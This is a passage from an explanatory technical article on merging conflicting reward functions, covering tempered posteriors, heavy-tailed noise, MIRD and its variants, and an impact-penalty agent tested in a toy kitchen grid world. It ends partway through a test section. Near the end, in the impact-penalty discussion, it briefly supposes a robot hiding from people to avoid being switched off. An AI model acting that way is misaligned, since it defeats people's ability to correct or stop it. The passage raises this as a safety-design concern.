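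Collecting more inputs of the same kind would make the problem worse. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that when no candidate matches the process that produced the data, the distribution concentrates near the closest candidate. Closeness means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. For Gaussian noise of fixed width, the closest candidate is the long-run average of the inputs. With 100 inputs, half of them 0 and half 10, the learner would settle on a weight of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

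*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points out that more data reduces the influence of a wrong prior but generally does not help with a wrong likelihood. The width of the distribution is also unreliable. If each input is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the average of 100 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.5, five times what the learner assumes. The learner's 95% interval would then contain the long-run average only about 24% of the time.

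Misspecification can cause Bayesian inference to fail even in simple models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes experiments that fitted a linear regression with constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured increasingly complicated models.

### Giving the inputs less weight

One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which produces a *tempered posterior*:

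$$P(\theta^* \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta^*)\, P(\text{data} \mid \theta^*)^{\eta}$$

A smaller power gives the data less influence. Lowering the rationality parameter $\beta$ has much the same effect. In the toast and cake example, a power of 1/5 turns the odds for $\beta = 5$ into the odds for $\beta = 1$.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, consider a model with Gaussian noise that assumes a standard deviation of $\sigma$ when the actual one is $\sigma^*$. A power of $(\sigma/\sigma^*)^2$ corrects the width exactly. For example, if the learner assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the actual value is 5, the power should be 1/25.

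Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a reason for using a power at all. Their *coarsened posterior* assumes that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model. The learner therefore considers how probable it is, under each candidate, that the ideal data would be close to the observed data, rather than identical to them. The distance allowed is itself uncertain, and its expected size is $1/\alpha$. If relative entropy (another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the distance, the result for $n$ observations is approximately a tempered posterior with the power

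$$\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

The $n$ observations then count as $n\zeta_n$ observations, which is always less than $\alpha$.

Miller and Dunson's example tests whether two outcomes of an experiment are equally likely when recording errors may shift their frequency by about 0.02. This tolerance gives $\alpha = 1{,}250$. If one outcome appears 51% of the time, the probability of equal chances falls toward zero under the ordinary posterior as the sample grows, but stays high under the coarsened posterior however much data there is. At 56%, it becomes low under both once the sample is large enough.

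If we apply the formula to reward sources with $\alpha = 2$, two sources count as one and a hundred count as just under two. Counting two as one would be right for Alice and the friend who only repeats what she said, but if the two sources are independent, the learner wastes half of the evidence. Miller and Dunson name this as the main disadvantage of their method. When the data contain fewer errors than expected, the distribution is wider than it needs to be.

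The data are of limited use for choosing the power. Wu and Martin used simulated data to compare four procedures for estimating it, and all four worked well when the model was only slightly wrong. In a linear regression where the amount of noise varied severely, one procedure still produced 95% intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. In a badly misspecified logistic regression, all four did poorly.

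Choosing the power is even harder with small samples. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, tried choosing the power that best predicted held-out data. In small samples this mostly selected either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which reduces the posterior to a single best estimate. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that another method, comparing the observed data with simulated data, cannot distinguish between powers in the standard Gaussian linear model. With only two input rewards, choosing the power is therefore mostly a matter of judging how reliable the sources are.

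A single power also applies equally to every feature. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) finds that one power can correct the uncertainty about all the parameters only if that uncertainty is off by the same factor in every direction. If Alice's words are unreliable about food but accurate about money, any single power will be wrong for at least one of them.

Even the right power changes only the width of the distribution. In Wu and Martin's regressions, the choice of procedure barely affected how far the centre was from the truth. With inputs of 0 and 10 and a power of 1/25, the distribution is still centred on 5, and a weight of 5 is 2.7 times as probable as either input.

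### Allowing for large errors

A different noise model can also move the centre. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) recommends heavy-tailed distributions for resolving conflicts. These resemble a Gaussian near the middle but assign much higher probability to large errors.

The Cauchy distribution is a simple heavy-tailed example. With inputs of 0 and 10 and a scale of 1, the learner's distribution becomes

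$$P(\theta \mid 0, 10) \propto \frac{1}{(1+\theta^2)\,(1+(\theta-10)^2)}$$

This distribution has two peaks, near 0.1 and 9.9, each about 7 times as high as its value at 5. About 26% of the probability is within one unit of each input, and only 5% is within one unit of the midpoint. One large error is now more probable than two medium ones, so the learner concludes that one of the sources is probably right. If the inputs are no more than 2 apart, there is a single peak between them. The distribution is therefore wide when the inputs conflict and narrow when they agree, which no fixed power can achieve.

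With several features, the result depends on how the learner assumes errors arise. If each weight has independent Cauchy noise and the inputs differ widely, there is a peak near every recombined reward. If a single heavy-tailed distribution covers all of a source's weights together, there are peaks only near the two inputs. The same assumption, whether errors occur in single features or in whole sources, determined how probable pasta should be.

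Heavy tails do not show which of two conflicting inputs is right, but a third, independent input can. With inputs of 0, 0 and 10, the Gaussian mean is 3.3, while the Cauchy distribution has a peak near 0 that is about 100 times as high as the one near 10. But if the two zeros come from Alice and the friend who repeats her words, they are not independent, and the 10 may be the only correct input.

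### One reward function for each environment

Multiplying likelihoods worked well in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, where designers wrote a separate reward function for each training environment. The researchers combined the functions with the formula

$$P(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \ldots, \tilde\theta^N) \propto P(\theta^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta^i \mid \theta^*, M_i)$$

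where $M_i$ is the environment for which the designer wrote $\tilde\theta^i$. Each likelihood comes from inverse reward design, so it depends on how well $\tilde\theta^i$ makes the robot behave in $M_i$. This makes the method different from the Gaussian one, which compares the weights themselves.

For example, a robot on one map has to cross either grass or gravel, and the designer wants it to take the gravel. She sets the reward weights to −2 for grass, −1 for gravel and 0 for mud. On a second map, the robot has to cross either gravel or mud. She prefers mud and sets the weights to 0 for grass, −3 for gravel and −1 for mud. The average weights are −1 for grass, −2 for gravel and −0.5 for mud, so a robot using them would cross the grass on the first map instead of the gravel.

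Inverse reward design avoids this mistake. It treats the first reward function as evidence that gravel is better than grass, and the second as evidence that mud is better than gravel. It infers nothing from the mud weight on the first map or the grass weight on the second, because neither affects the robot's path. The resulting behaviours are compatible even though the two sets of weights look contradictory.

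The researchers tested the method with 30 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants used sliders to set weights for different types of terrain in five grid worlds, none of which contained every type. They first designed a separate reward for each grid world and then a single reward for all five. In both cases they saw the path that a hidden true reward would produce and tried to match it. The researchers then used 100 new grid worlds to measure *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible path.

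In a second study, 60 participants set four weights that controlled how far a simulated robot arm kept from a person's head, their torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also rated the process 84.6% easier.

Part of this gain might have come from treating the designer's reward as evidence rather than from dividing the task. To check this, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single joint reward. Separate design still had significantly lower regret in both studies.

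Three more grid-world studies, with 80 participants each, tested for conditions that might eliminate the advantage. The average gains across these studies were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret.

- **Features in each environment.** Separate design was better when each grid world contained three or four of the five features. The two methods performed about equally with two features or with all five. The researchers had expected this, because with two features the tradeoff is trivial, and with all five the designer has to consider every weight each time.
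- **Difficulty of each environment.** In some grid worlds only a narrow range of weights produced the desired path. The reduction in regret was smaller for these and no longer statistically significant.
- **Number of environments.** Separate design saved time with five environments, but the difference was not significant with three, seven or nine. Regret was still lower overall.

These studies tested Bayes' rule under favourable conditions. Every participant aimed for a path that was optimal under the same true reward, so the assumption behind the likelihoods was nearly correct. Nobody wrote a reward for the wrong goal, as Alice might when she wants to impress her friends. The researchers also planned with the mean of the distribution, so the regret figures do not show whether its width was right.

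### Adding the weights

The other four reward-space methods do not model how an input comes to be wrong. They construct a reward, or a set of rewards, directly from the input weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the five methods on their desiderata as follows:

| Method | Strongest version of informativeness met | Covers recombined rewards | Covers intermediate tradeoffs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
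| Gaussian | none | yes | yes | no |
| Adding | medium | no | no | no |
| Mixtures of the inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Mixtures of recombined rewards | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform points | weak | yes | no | yes |

Adding produces a single reward:

$$\theta = \tilde\theta^1 + \alpha\,\tilde\theta^2$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of the second input. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining people's utility functions gives some support to this method. It implies that maximising a fixed weighted sum leads to an outcome that cannot improve for one person without getting worse for another, but only if the utility functions are correct.

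Rescaling a reward function doesn't change the behaviour it produces alone, but it does change the sum. Alice's two flight rewards, (−1, −9) and (−9, −1), add up to (−10, −10). An hour is then worth one dollar, and the assistant books the 2-dollar flight. Doubling the first reward function gives a sum of (−11, −19), which leads to the 6-dollar flight, and multiplying it by ten leads to the 9-dollar flight. In each case the assistant has a single reward function, so it has no reason to ask Alice anything.

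Adding does preserve behaviour on which the inputs agree completely. Suppose a behaviour with feature expectations $\mathcal{F}$ is optimal for both inputs, and let $\mathcal{F}'$ be the feature expectations of any other behaviour. Then

$$\tilde\theta^{1\top}\mathcal{F} \ge \tilde\theta^{1\top}\mathcal{F}' \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde\theta^{2\top}\mathcal{F} \ge \tilde\theta^{2\top}\mathcal{F}'$$

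Multiply the first inequality by a positive number $a$ and the second by a positive number $b$, and add them:

$$(a\tilde\theta^1 + b\tilde\theta^2)^\top\mathcal{F} \ge (a\tilde\theta^1 + b\tilde\theta^2)^\top\mathcal{F}'$$

The behaviour is therefore also optimal for the combined reward whenever $a$ and $b$ are positive. The signs matter because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

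The proof requires a single behaviour that is optimal for both inputs. If the inputs lead to different behaviours that share only one feature, adding can lose that feature. Suppose Alice can have toast at home, cake at home or a restaurant meal, and the features are health, taste and home cooking. One input rewards only health and the other only taste:

| Option | Features | Score under (1, 0, 0) | Score under (0, 1, 0) | Score under the sum |
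|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast at home | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cake at home | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restaurant meal | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Each reward function alone leads to a meal at home, but their sum leads to the restaurant. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the two agreed. If Alice cares about health and taste equally and about nothing else, the restaurant is the best choice and the agreement was a coincidence. If she also wants to save money, the agreement contained information about that preference which neither reward function expressed as a weight, and adding them discarded it.

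### Mixtures of the inputs

Instead of one sum, the learner can consider every weighted average of the two inputs:

$$\theta = b\,\tilde\theta^1 + (1-b)\,\tilde\theta^2, \qquad 0 \le b \le 1$$

It draws $b$ at random, which gives a distribution over rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call these averages *convex combinations*. In their experiments, they draw $b$ from a $\text{Beta}(0.5, 0.5)$ distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1.

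With Alice's flights, the mixtures cover every value of an hour between 1/9 and 9 dollars. Each of the four flights gets between about 16% and 33% of the probability, so the assistant has a good reason to ask her. This works because there are only two features. With more features, changing $b$ shifts all the tradeoffs together. If the inputs also differ on stopovers, the true reward might combine the first input's value of time with the second input's weight on stopovers, which no mixture can do.

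The method can also leave out recombined rewards. In the toy kitchen, every mixture of the inputs (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) has the form $(3b,\ 3-3b,\ 1)$. The larger of the first two weights is always at least 1.5, so no mixture leads to pasta.

The mixtures preserve complete agreement, by the same proof as for adding, but they can still lose agreement on a single feature. The restaurant meal scores 0.8 under every mixture, the toast scores $b$ and the cake scores $1-b$, so the restaurant meal scores highest whenever $b$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. With the Beta distribution above, that happens about 41% of the time.

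### Mixtures of recombined rewards

The next method takes weighted averages of all $2^m$ recombined rewards, where $m$ is the number of features on which the inputs differ:

$$\theta = \sum_{j=1}^{2^m} b_j\,\theta^{(j)}, \qquad b_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j b_j = 1$$

Here $\theta^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th recombined reward. The averages can place each weight anywhere between its two input values, independently of the others, so they cover all the recombined rewards and all the intermediate tradeoffs. However, the method preserves agreement between the inputs only if every recombined reward leads to the same behaviour. With Alice's two flats, for instance, the method includes some rewards that favour flat B, even though both inputs favour flat A.

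Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw the rewards' probabilities $b_j$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares, and again set its parameters to 0.5. If the inputs differ on two features, each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between its two input values. If they differ on ten, each weight is an average over 1,024 rewards, half with one input's value and half with the other's, and is almost always close to the midpoint. For a feature with input weights of 0 and 10, the resulting weight has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

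That is less than a third of the width of the Gaussian distribution with unit noise, so a method designed to cover more errors concentrates probability more tightly around the compromise. Smaller Dirichlet parameters prevent this, because each draw then puts most of the probability on a few of the recombined rewards. With ten differing features, the parameters would have to be about 0.002 for each weight to be uniformly distributed between its input values.

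### Equal probability for every recombined reward

As the Dirichlet parameters approach zero, each draw puts almost all of its weight on a single recombined reward. The limit is the *uniform points* method:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2^m} \quad \text{for each recombined reward } \theta$$

This distribution is easy to sample from, because the learner can toss a coin for each feature to decide which input reward function's weight to copy. But it covers no intermediate tradeoffs. For Alice's flights, it never leads to the 6-dollar option.

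As with the pasta reward, equal probabilities are right if errors are independent and equally likely. With ten differing features, each recombined reward and each input reward has a probability of about 0.1%. Even if everything inferred from Alice's words is correct, the true reward therefore has a probability of only 0.1%. The behaviour it leads to may be more probable, because other recombined rewards may lead to the same behaviour, but this depends on the environment.

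### The effect of scale on balance

Suppose one input has a weight of 0.01 on cake and the other has a weight of 1 on toast. Each input alone always leads to its own dish. A mixture leads to cake only if $b$ exceeds 0.99, which gives cake a probability of about 6% under the Beta distribution above. With a cake weight of 0.7, that probability is about 44%. Under the uniform points method, toast is favored two to one at both weights.

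Rescaling the inputs so that their weights are equally large would correct the mixtures in this case, but not in every environment. The right scale depends on what the agent can do in the environment, and the weights contain no information about that. For example, if a kitchen's flour can make either one cake or ten slices of toast, and the weight on each dish is 1, a mixture leads to cake only if $b$ exceeds 10/11. Cake then has a probability of about 20%.

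## What changes if behaviours are combined instead?

The weights of an input reward do not show how an agent would behave. A learner can find out by simulating an agent under each input, and then combine the behaviours instead of the weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a *behaviour-space method* of this kind, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD). As in inverse reward design, they assume that each input leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. The two inputs may suit different tasks, however, such as making cake and making toast.

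### How MIRD draws a reward

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. MIRD produces each reward in its distribution as follows.

1. Draw a mixing share $b$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, follow the first input reward with probability $b$ and the second otherwise.
3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one agent had produced it.
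4. Keep this reward function and start again with a new $b$.

For example, if $b$ is 0.7 and the learner simulates ten trajectories, about seven will make cake and three will make toast. Under the same $\text{Beta}(0.5, 0.5)$ distribution as for mixtures of the inputs, one input has more than a 90% share in about 41% of draws.

The inputs affect the result only through the trajectories, so the learner could replace an input reward with a policy, such as one that imitates a person.

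### Fitting one reward to mixed behaviour

Step 3 uses *maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that leads to behaviour with the same feature expectations as the trajectories. If the true reward is linear in the features, this behaviour has the same true return as the trajectories.

Many policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose the one whose actions are the most random, given what the agent knows when it takes each of them. They prove that this choice minimises the worst-case error in predicting the agent's actions. The resulting policy is

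$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(k\,[Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)]\big), \qquad V_t(s) = \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_a \exp\big(k\,Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing with the same policy. The rationality parameter $k$ works like $\beta$ in the model of human choice. Working out these values backwards from the last step is called *soft value iteration*.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find the weights. The learner starts with a guess, computes the policy, and compares its feature expectations $\mathcal{F}^{\theta}$ with the average feature totals of the trajectories, $\mathcal{F}^{D}$. It then adjusts the weights by a small step $\eta$ and repeats:

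$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\mathcal{F}^{D} - \mathcal{F}^{\theta})$$

If the trajectories contain more cake than the policy makes, the weight on cake rises. The weights stop changing when the policy matches the trajectories on every feature.

In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $\exp(k\,\theta^\top f(\tau))$. Gleave and Toyer warn against using this shortcut where outcomes are uncertain, because it can make a risky path look attractive when its lucky outcome has a high reward, as if the agent could choose which outcome occurs.

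The method suits MIRD because it does not require the trajectories to be optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with maximum-margin methods, which work well when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart and his co-authors compared the two approaches on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect attempts to hover. The maximum-margin method did poorly because no optimal flight path matched the feature totals of the attempts. A mixture of cake and toast poses the same problem, because an agent that strictly prefers one never makes the other.

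### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 in the paper states that every reward $\theta$ in the MIRD distribution leads to a mixture of the two input behaviours:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \alpha\,\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If a share $b$ of the trajectories comes from the first input, the whole set's feature expectations are this mixture with $\alpha = b$. The fitted reward matches the set, so it has the same feature expectations.

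If both inputs have the same expected total for some feature, every mixture has that total too. MIRD therefore meets the strong version of informativeness, which none of the reward-space methods does. In Alice's choice between toast at home, cake at home and a restaurant meal, suppose one input rewards only health and the other only taste, each with a weight of 10, and $k = 1$. Under either input, the simulated agent eats at home about 88% of the time and at the restaurant 12%, so every sampled reward must produce the same split.

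Neither input reward gives any weight to home cooking, but MIRD infers a preference for it from the agreement between the inputs. With an even mixture, a fit that starts from zero ends with a weight of about 1.1 on home cooking and −0.3 on both health and taste.

A symmetric Beta distribution gives balance because neither input has an advantage. The size of the weights then matters only through its effect on the simulated agent's behaviour. But the agent must be rational enough to act on small weights. With a weight of 0.01 on cake and zero on toast, an agent choosing between them makes cake only 50.2% of the time when $k = 1$, and 99% of the time when $k = 500$.

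Theorem 2 concerns the true return, and states that the worst reward in the distribution does as well as the worse of the two inputs:

$$\min_{\theta \in \text{support}} \theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \min\left(\theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1},\; \theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}\right)$$

By Theorem 1, the true return of any sampled reward is a weighted average of the true returns of the two inputs, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for following a reward from a combined distribution.

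The first corollary shows that, when MIRD uses a symmetric Beta distribution, the average behaviour across its sampled rewards is halfway between the two input behaviours. An agent that follows one sampled reward therefore earns the same true return, on average, as an agent that tosses a coin to choose which input to follow. The distribution is more useful to an agent that weighs many possible rewards before it acts, but neither theorem covers such an agent.

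### Where the guarantees stop

The paper's general framework assumes an agent that maximises expected reward, which amounts to maximising the average of the sampled rewards. This average can lose an agreement that each sampled reward preserves.

In the meals example, suppose the learner draws $b = 1$ once and $b = 0$ once. With exact matching, fitting recovers the two inputs, or rewards that lead to the same choices. Their average has weights of 5 on health and 5 on taste, which gives the restaurant meal 8 points and each home meal 5. An agent with $k = 1$ eats at home only 9% of the time, down from 88%. Drawing many values from $\text{Beta}(0.5, 0.5)$ reduces the loss, but the share of home meals still falls to 79%. If Alice cares only about home cooking, the averaged reward does worse than either input, so the bound in Theorem 2 does not extend to it.

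The theorems also require exact matching, while the learner simulates a finite number of trajectories. The share of trajectories from each input can differ from $b$ by chance without harm, because any other share is still a mixture. Chance variation in what each simulated agent does matters more. If each trajectory has a 12% chance of a restaurant meal, 28% of sets of ten trajectories contain none and about 11% contain three or more. The agreement then holds on average across sets, but not for each sampled reward.

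If a set contains no restaurant meals, no finite weights can match it exactly, because they always give a restaurant meal some probability. The weights therefore keep growing as the fit improves. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) notes that the usual best estimate does not exist in such cases, and that such cases become more likely as a model gains dimensions. The learner can stop early or use a prior that favours small weights, but the match is then only approximate.

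Matching also depends on the agent acting with the same $k$ as the simulation. Ziebart and colleagues observe that usually no truly optimal policy has the required feature totals, though many random policies do. If a reward is fitted to equal amounts of cake and toast, an agent that always takes the best action will make only one of them unless their values are exactly equal. Raising $k$ brings soft value iteration arbitrarily close to ordinary planning, but the theorem holds only if the reward was fitted with that same $k$.

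None of this protects people when both inputs are wrong at once. If both lead the robot to wash a delicate pan with soap, every sampled reward will also lead it to use soap, and Theorem 2 guarantees only that the result is no worse than ruining the pan.

MIRD also loses inverse reward design's protection against lava. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava totals are zero for both the trajectories and the policy, so the learner never adjusts that weight. If the fit starts from zero, the lava weight stays at zero in every sampled reward. Inverse reward design keeps a wide range of possible weights, but MIRD keeps only one best reward for each set of trajectories, so its distribution reflects uncertainty about which behaviour is right, not about which reward explains that behaviour. Gleave and Toyer describe Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative that gives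 probability to every compatible reward but is difficult to scale.

### The flights again

Alice's flights show how mixing behaviours can affect the weights, though this calculation is not in the paper. One input leads to the cheapest flight (1 dollar, 9 hours) and the other to the shortest (9 dollars, 1 hour). An even mixture costs 5 dollars and takes 5 hours on average, so dollars and hours add up to 10, compared with only 7 and 8 for the two compromise flights.

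Let $d$ be the fitted weight on dollars and $h$ the fitted weight on hours. To reproduce the mixture, the reward must make the cheapest and the shortest flight both more likely than the 2-dollar flight, which takes 5 hours. This requires

$$d + 9h > 2d + 5h \quad\text{and}\quad 9d + h > 2d + 5h$$

The first inequality simplifies to $4h > d$ and the second to $7d > 4h$. Together they give $7d > 4h > d$, so both weights must be positive. The fitted reward is therefore higher for flights that cost more and take longer, although both inputs had negative weights on dollars and hours.

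With $k = 1$ and an unlimited number of trajectories, the weights are about +2.3 each. Both weights stay positive even if only 1% of the trajectories come from the input that favours cheap flights, at about +2.7 per dollar and +2.1 per hour.

If the data contained five trajectories of each flight and no others, the weights would grow without limit, as in the sets without restaurant meals. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (2009) describes the general pattern, in which the probability of the observed kind of outcome approaches one as the weights move in a certain direction, here towards a higher total. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 around zero for each weight keeps each one at about +1. The agent then books the cheapest or the shortest flight 91% of the time.

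Even a set without mixing can produce a weight with the wrong sign. Under $\text{Beta}(0.5, 0.5)$, all ten trajectories come from the same input in about 35% of sets. If all ten book the cheapest flight, the same prior leads to weights of about −0.25 per dollar and +0.9 per hour. The cheapest flight is also the longest, so the learner cannot tell whether the agent chose it for its price or its duration. Krasheninnikov et al. report a similar effect in their toy kitchen, where trajectories that all make toast can lead to a negative weight on cake.

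Theorems 1 and 2 still hold in the original environment with the positive weights, but the mixture is a poor choice for Alice. The 2-dollar flight takes 5 hours, the same as the mixture's average, and costs 3 dollars less. If an hour is worth 1 dollar to her, the mixture has an average cost of 10 dollars, while choosing at random among all four flights would average 8.75 dollars. Peschl (2021) combines several human norms into a single policy that, unlike the mixture of flights, is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy can improve on it in one respect without doing worse in another.

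Reusing the reward in a new environment can cause greater harm. Suppose a new flight costs 10 dollars and takes 10 hours, making it more expensive and slower than all the others. With weights of +1 on dollars and hours, it scores 20 and the old flights score at most 10, so the assistant books it almost every time. The reward-space methods would practically never make this mistake here, because they all work with the input weights, which are negative for both features, and would rank the new flight last.

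Forbidding positive weights would avoid the problem, but the two inequalities imply that none of the remaining rewards could reproduce the mixture. In this case, a method can keep the signs of the input weights or satisfy Theorem 1, but not both.

Inverse reinforcement learning in general has a further source of error in new environments. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee the right optimal policies once the effects of actions change, even when the model is correct. However, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert still works when the effects of actions change slightly.

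Skalse and Abate distinguish between using an inferred reward to imitate an agent and using it to understand what the agent wants. For imitation, the reward can have the wrong signs as long as it reproduces the agent's behaviour. MIRD's guarantees cover imitating the behaviour of the input rewards in the training environment, but a new environment requires a reward that correctly captures what people want.

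### Including the recombined rewards

MIRD does not cover the recombined rewards. In the toy kitchen, no trajectory makes pasta, so no sampled reward leads to it.

A variant called *MIRD independent features* (MIRD-IF) changes only the second step of the algorithm. The learner draws the reward for each trajectory from all the recombined rewards instead of just the two inputs. It replaces the single share $b$ with a list of shares, one for each recombined reward, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.

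In the kitchen example, one of the four recombined rewards leads to pasta, so some trajectories now include making pasta and some of the fitted rewards favour it. An agent that uses this distribution therefore has a reason to keep its flour.

Because of the same change, MIRD-IF no longer meets the strong or medium versions of informativeness, only the weak one. Both inputs favour avoiding pasta, but the distribution no longer does. Like mixtures of recombined rewards, MIRD-IF can also favour Alice's flat B when both inputs favour flat A.

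With the flights, MIRD-IF can also produce compromises that MIRD does not. Two of the four recombined rewards favour the 2-dollar flight. If half the trajectories in a set book that flight and half book the 9-dollar one, the average cost is 5.50 dollars and the average duration is 3 hours. With $k = 1$, a reward of about −0.18 per dollar and −0.35 per hour matches these averages. An hour is then worth about 2 dollars, and the best choice is the 6-dollar flight, which none of the recombined rewards favours. Sets that consist mostly of the cheapest and the shortest flight still produce positive weights.

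This coverage applies to behaviour in the training environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that MIRD-IF supports rewards that lead to the same behaviours as the recombined rewards, but not necessarily the recombined rewards themselves. The coverage can therefore fail in a new environment, whereas the uniform points method includes the recombined rewards exactly.

### All seven methods compared

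The paper compares the methods on its desiderata as follows:

| Method | Strongest version of informativeness met | Covers recombined rewards | Covers intermediate tradeoffs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | none | yes | yes | no |
| Mixtures of the inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Mixtures of recombined rewards | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
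| Uniform points | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

MIRD is the only method that meets strong informativeness. The four methods that cover the recombined rewards meet at most the weak version. MIRD-IF differs from mixtures of recombined rewards only in being better balanced, and it is not fully balanced. When more of the recombined rewards lead to toast than to cake, it also simulates more toast than cake.

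Both variants also require far more computation than the reward-space methods, which can produce a reward by drawing a few random numbers. MIRD needs a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning for each sampled reward, and each run solves a new planning problem every time it adjusts the weights. If a run takes 200 adjustments, a distribution of 1,000 rewards requires solving 200,000 planning problems. MIRD-IF also has to plan for every recombined reward it draws.

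This is practical in a toy kitchen, where the learner knows the effect of every action and can list all the states. For realistic environments, Krasheninnikov and his co-authors suggest replacing the fitting step with a method based on neural networks, but warn that running it once per sample could take too much computation. They propose investigating Bayesian neural networks, which could represent the whole distribution without a separate run for each reward.

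## What did the tests show?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested all seven methods in Cooking, a toy kitchen grid world. The agent can cook only when it stands to the left of flour or dough. Every cooking step is irreversible, so making dough rules out pasta and baking a cake rules out toast. The reward depends on what the kitchen contains, so a finished cake adds its weight to the reward again at every later step.

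### A planner that protects options

The ideal test agent would earn reward, ask questions and keep its options open at the same time. Existing planners of this kind worked only where option value did not matter, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that they took too much computation to run. The researchers therefore tested option value separately, with a modified form of *attainable utility preservation*.

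*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the original method. The agent has one main reward function and a set of auxiliary ones. Its attainable utility for a reward function is the total it could still collect if it pursued that function from now on, and it is penalized whenever an action changes its attainable utility for the auxiliary functions. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough to discourage side effects. Breaking or blocking something tends to interfere with many goals at once, so protecting a few arbitrary goals often protects the right one too.

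In the kitchen, the learner's reward distribution takes the place of the random functions, so the agent protects an option only if some reward in the distribution favours it. Let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the total that the agent can expect under reward $r$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards does whatever is best for $r$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the impact of an action is

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

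and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$$

The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, was 1 in the tests unless stated otherwise. The discount was 0.98, so a reward counts 2% less for each step of delay. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked every result over five random seeds.

A simplified kitchen shows how the rule works. Suppose cooking takes one step, there is no time limit, and half the distribution gives a weight of 1 to cake only and the other half to toast only. Take $Q(s,a)$ to be the value under the average of these rewards. If the agent has dough and makes toast at once, it can expect 24.5 points, against 24.0 if it waits a step. But making toast destroys all the value cake would have had under the half of the distribution that rewards cake, an impact of about 24. The agent therefore leaves the dough alone. Making dough from flour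 has no impact, because both cake and toast require it, so the agent does that right away.

The formula differs from the original in two ways. First, it counts only losses, whereas Turner and colleagues also penalise an agent for becoming better able to pursue an auxiliary reward. They do this so that people can correct the agent. If people are about to switch a robot off, the robot can achieve more by hiding from them than by doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. For a cook that only needs to keep its ingredients, becoming more capable does no harm. The kitchen has no off switch, so the tests do not show whether the change would be safe elsewhere.

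Second, the agent applies the penalty when it selects an action, not in the reward it plans with. Turner and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, so their planner accounts for future penalties. If the penalty for the final step is large enough, their agent avoids the whole plan and does not even make dough. In the kitchen, $Q(s,a)$ ignores future penalties, so the agent starts the plan and stops just before the step that would destroy an option. In real use, that would be the time to ask Alice what she wants.

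### Flour or dough

The first test used the two inputs for which coverage and strong informativeness conflict, with weights of 3, 0 and 1 on cake, toast and pasta, and 0, 3 and 1. Coverage requires the agent to save the flour, and strong informativeness requires it to make dough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the same behaviour under both standards:

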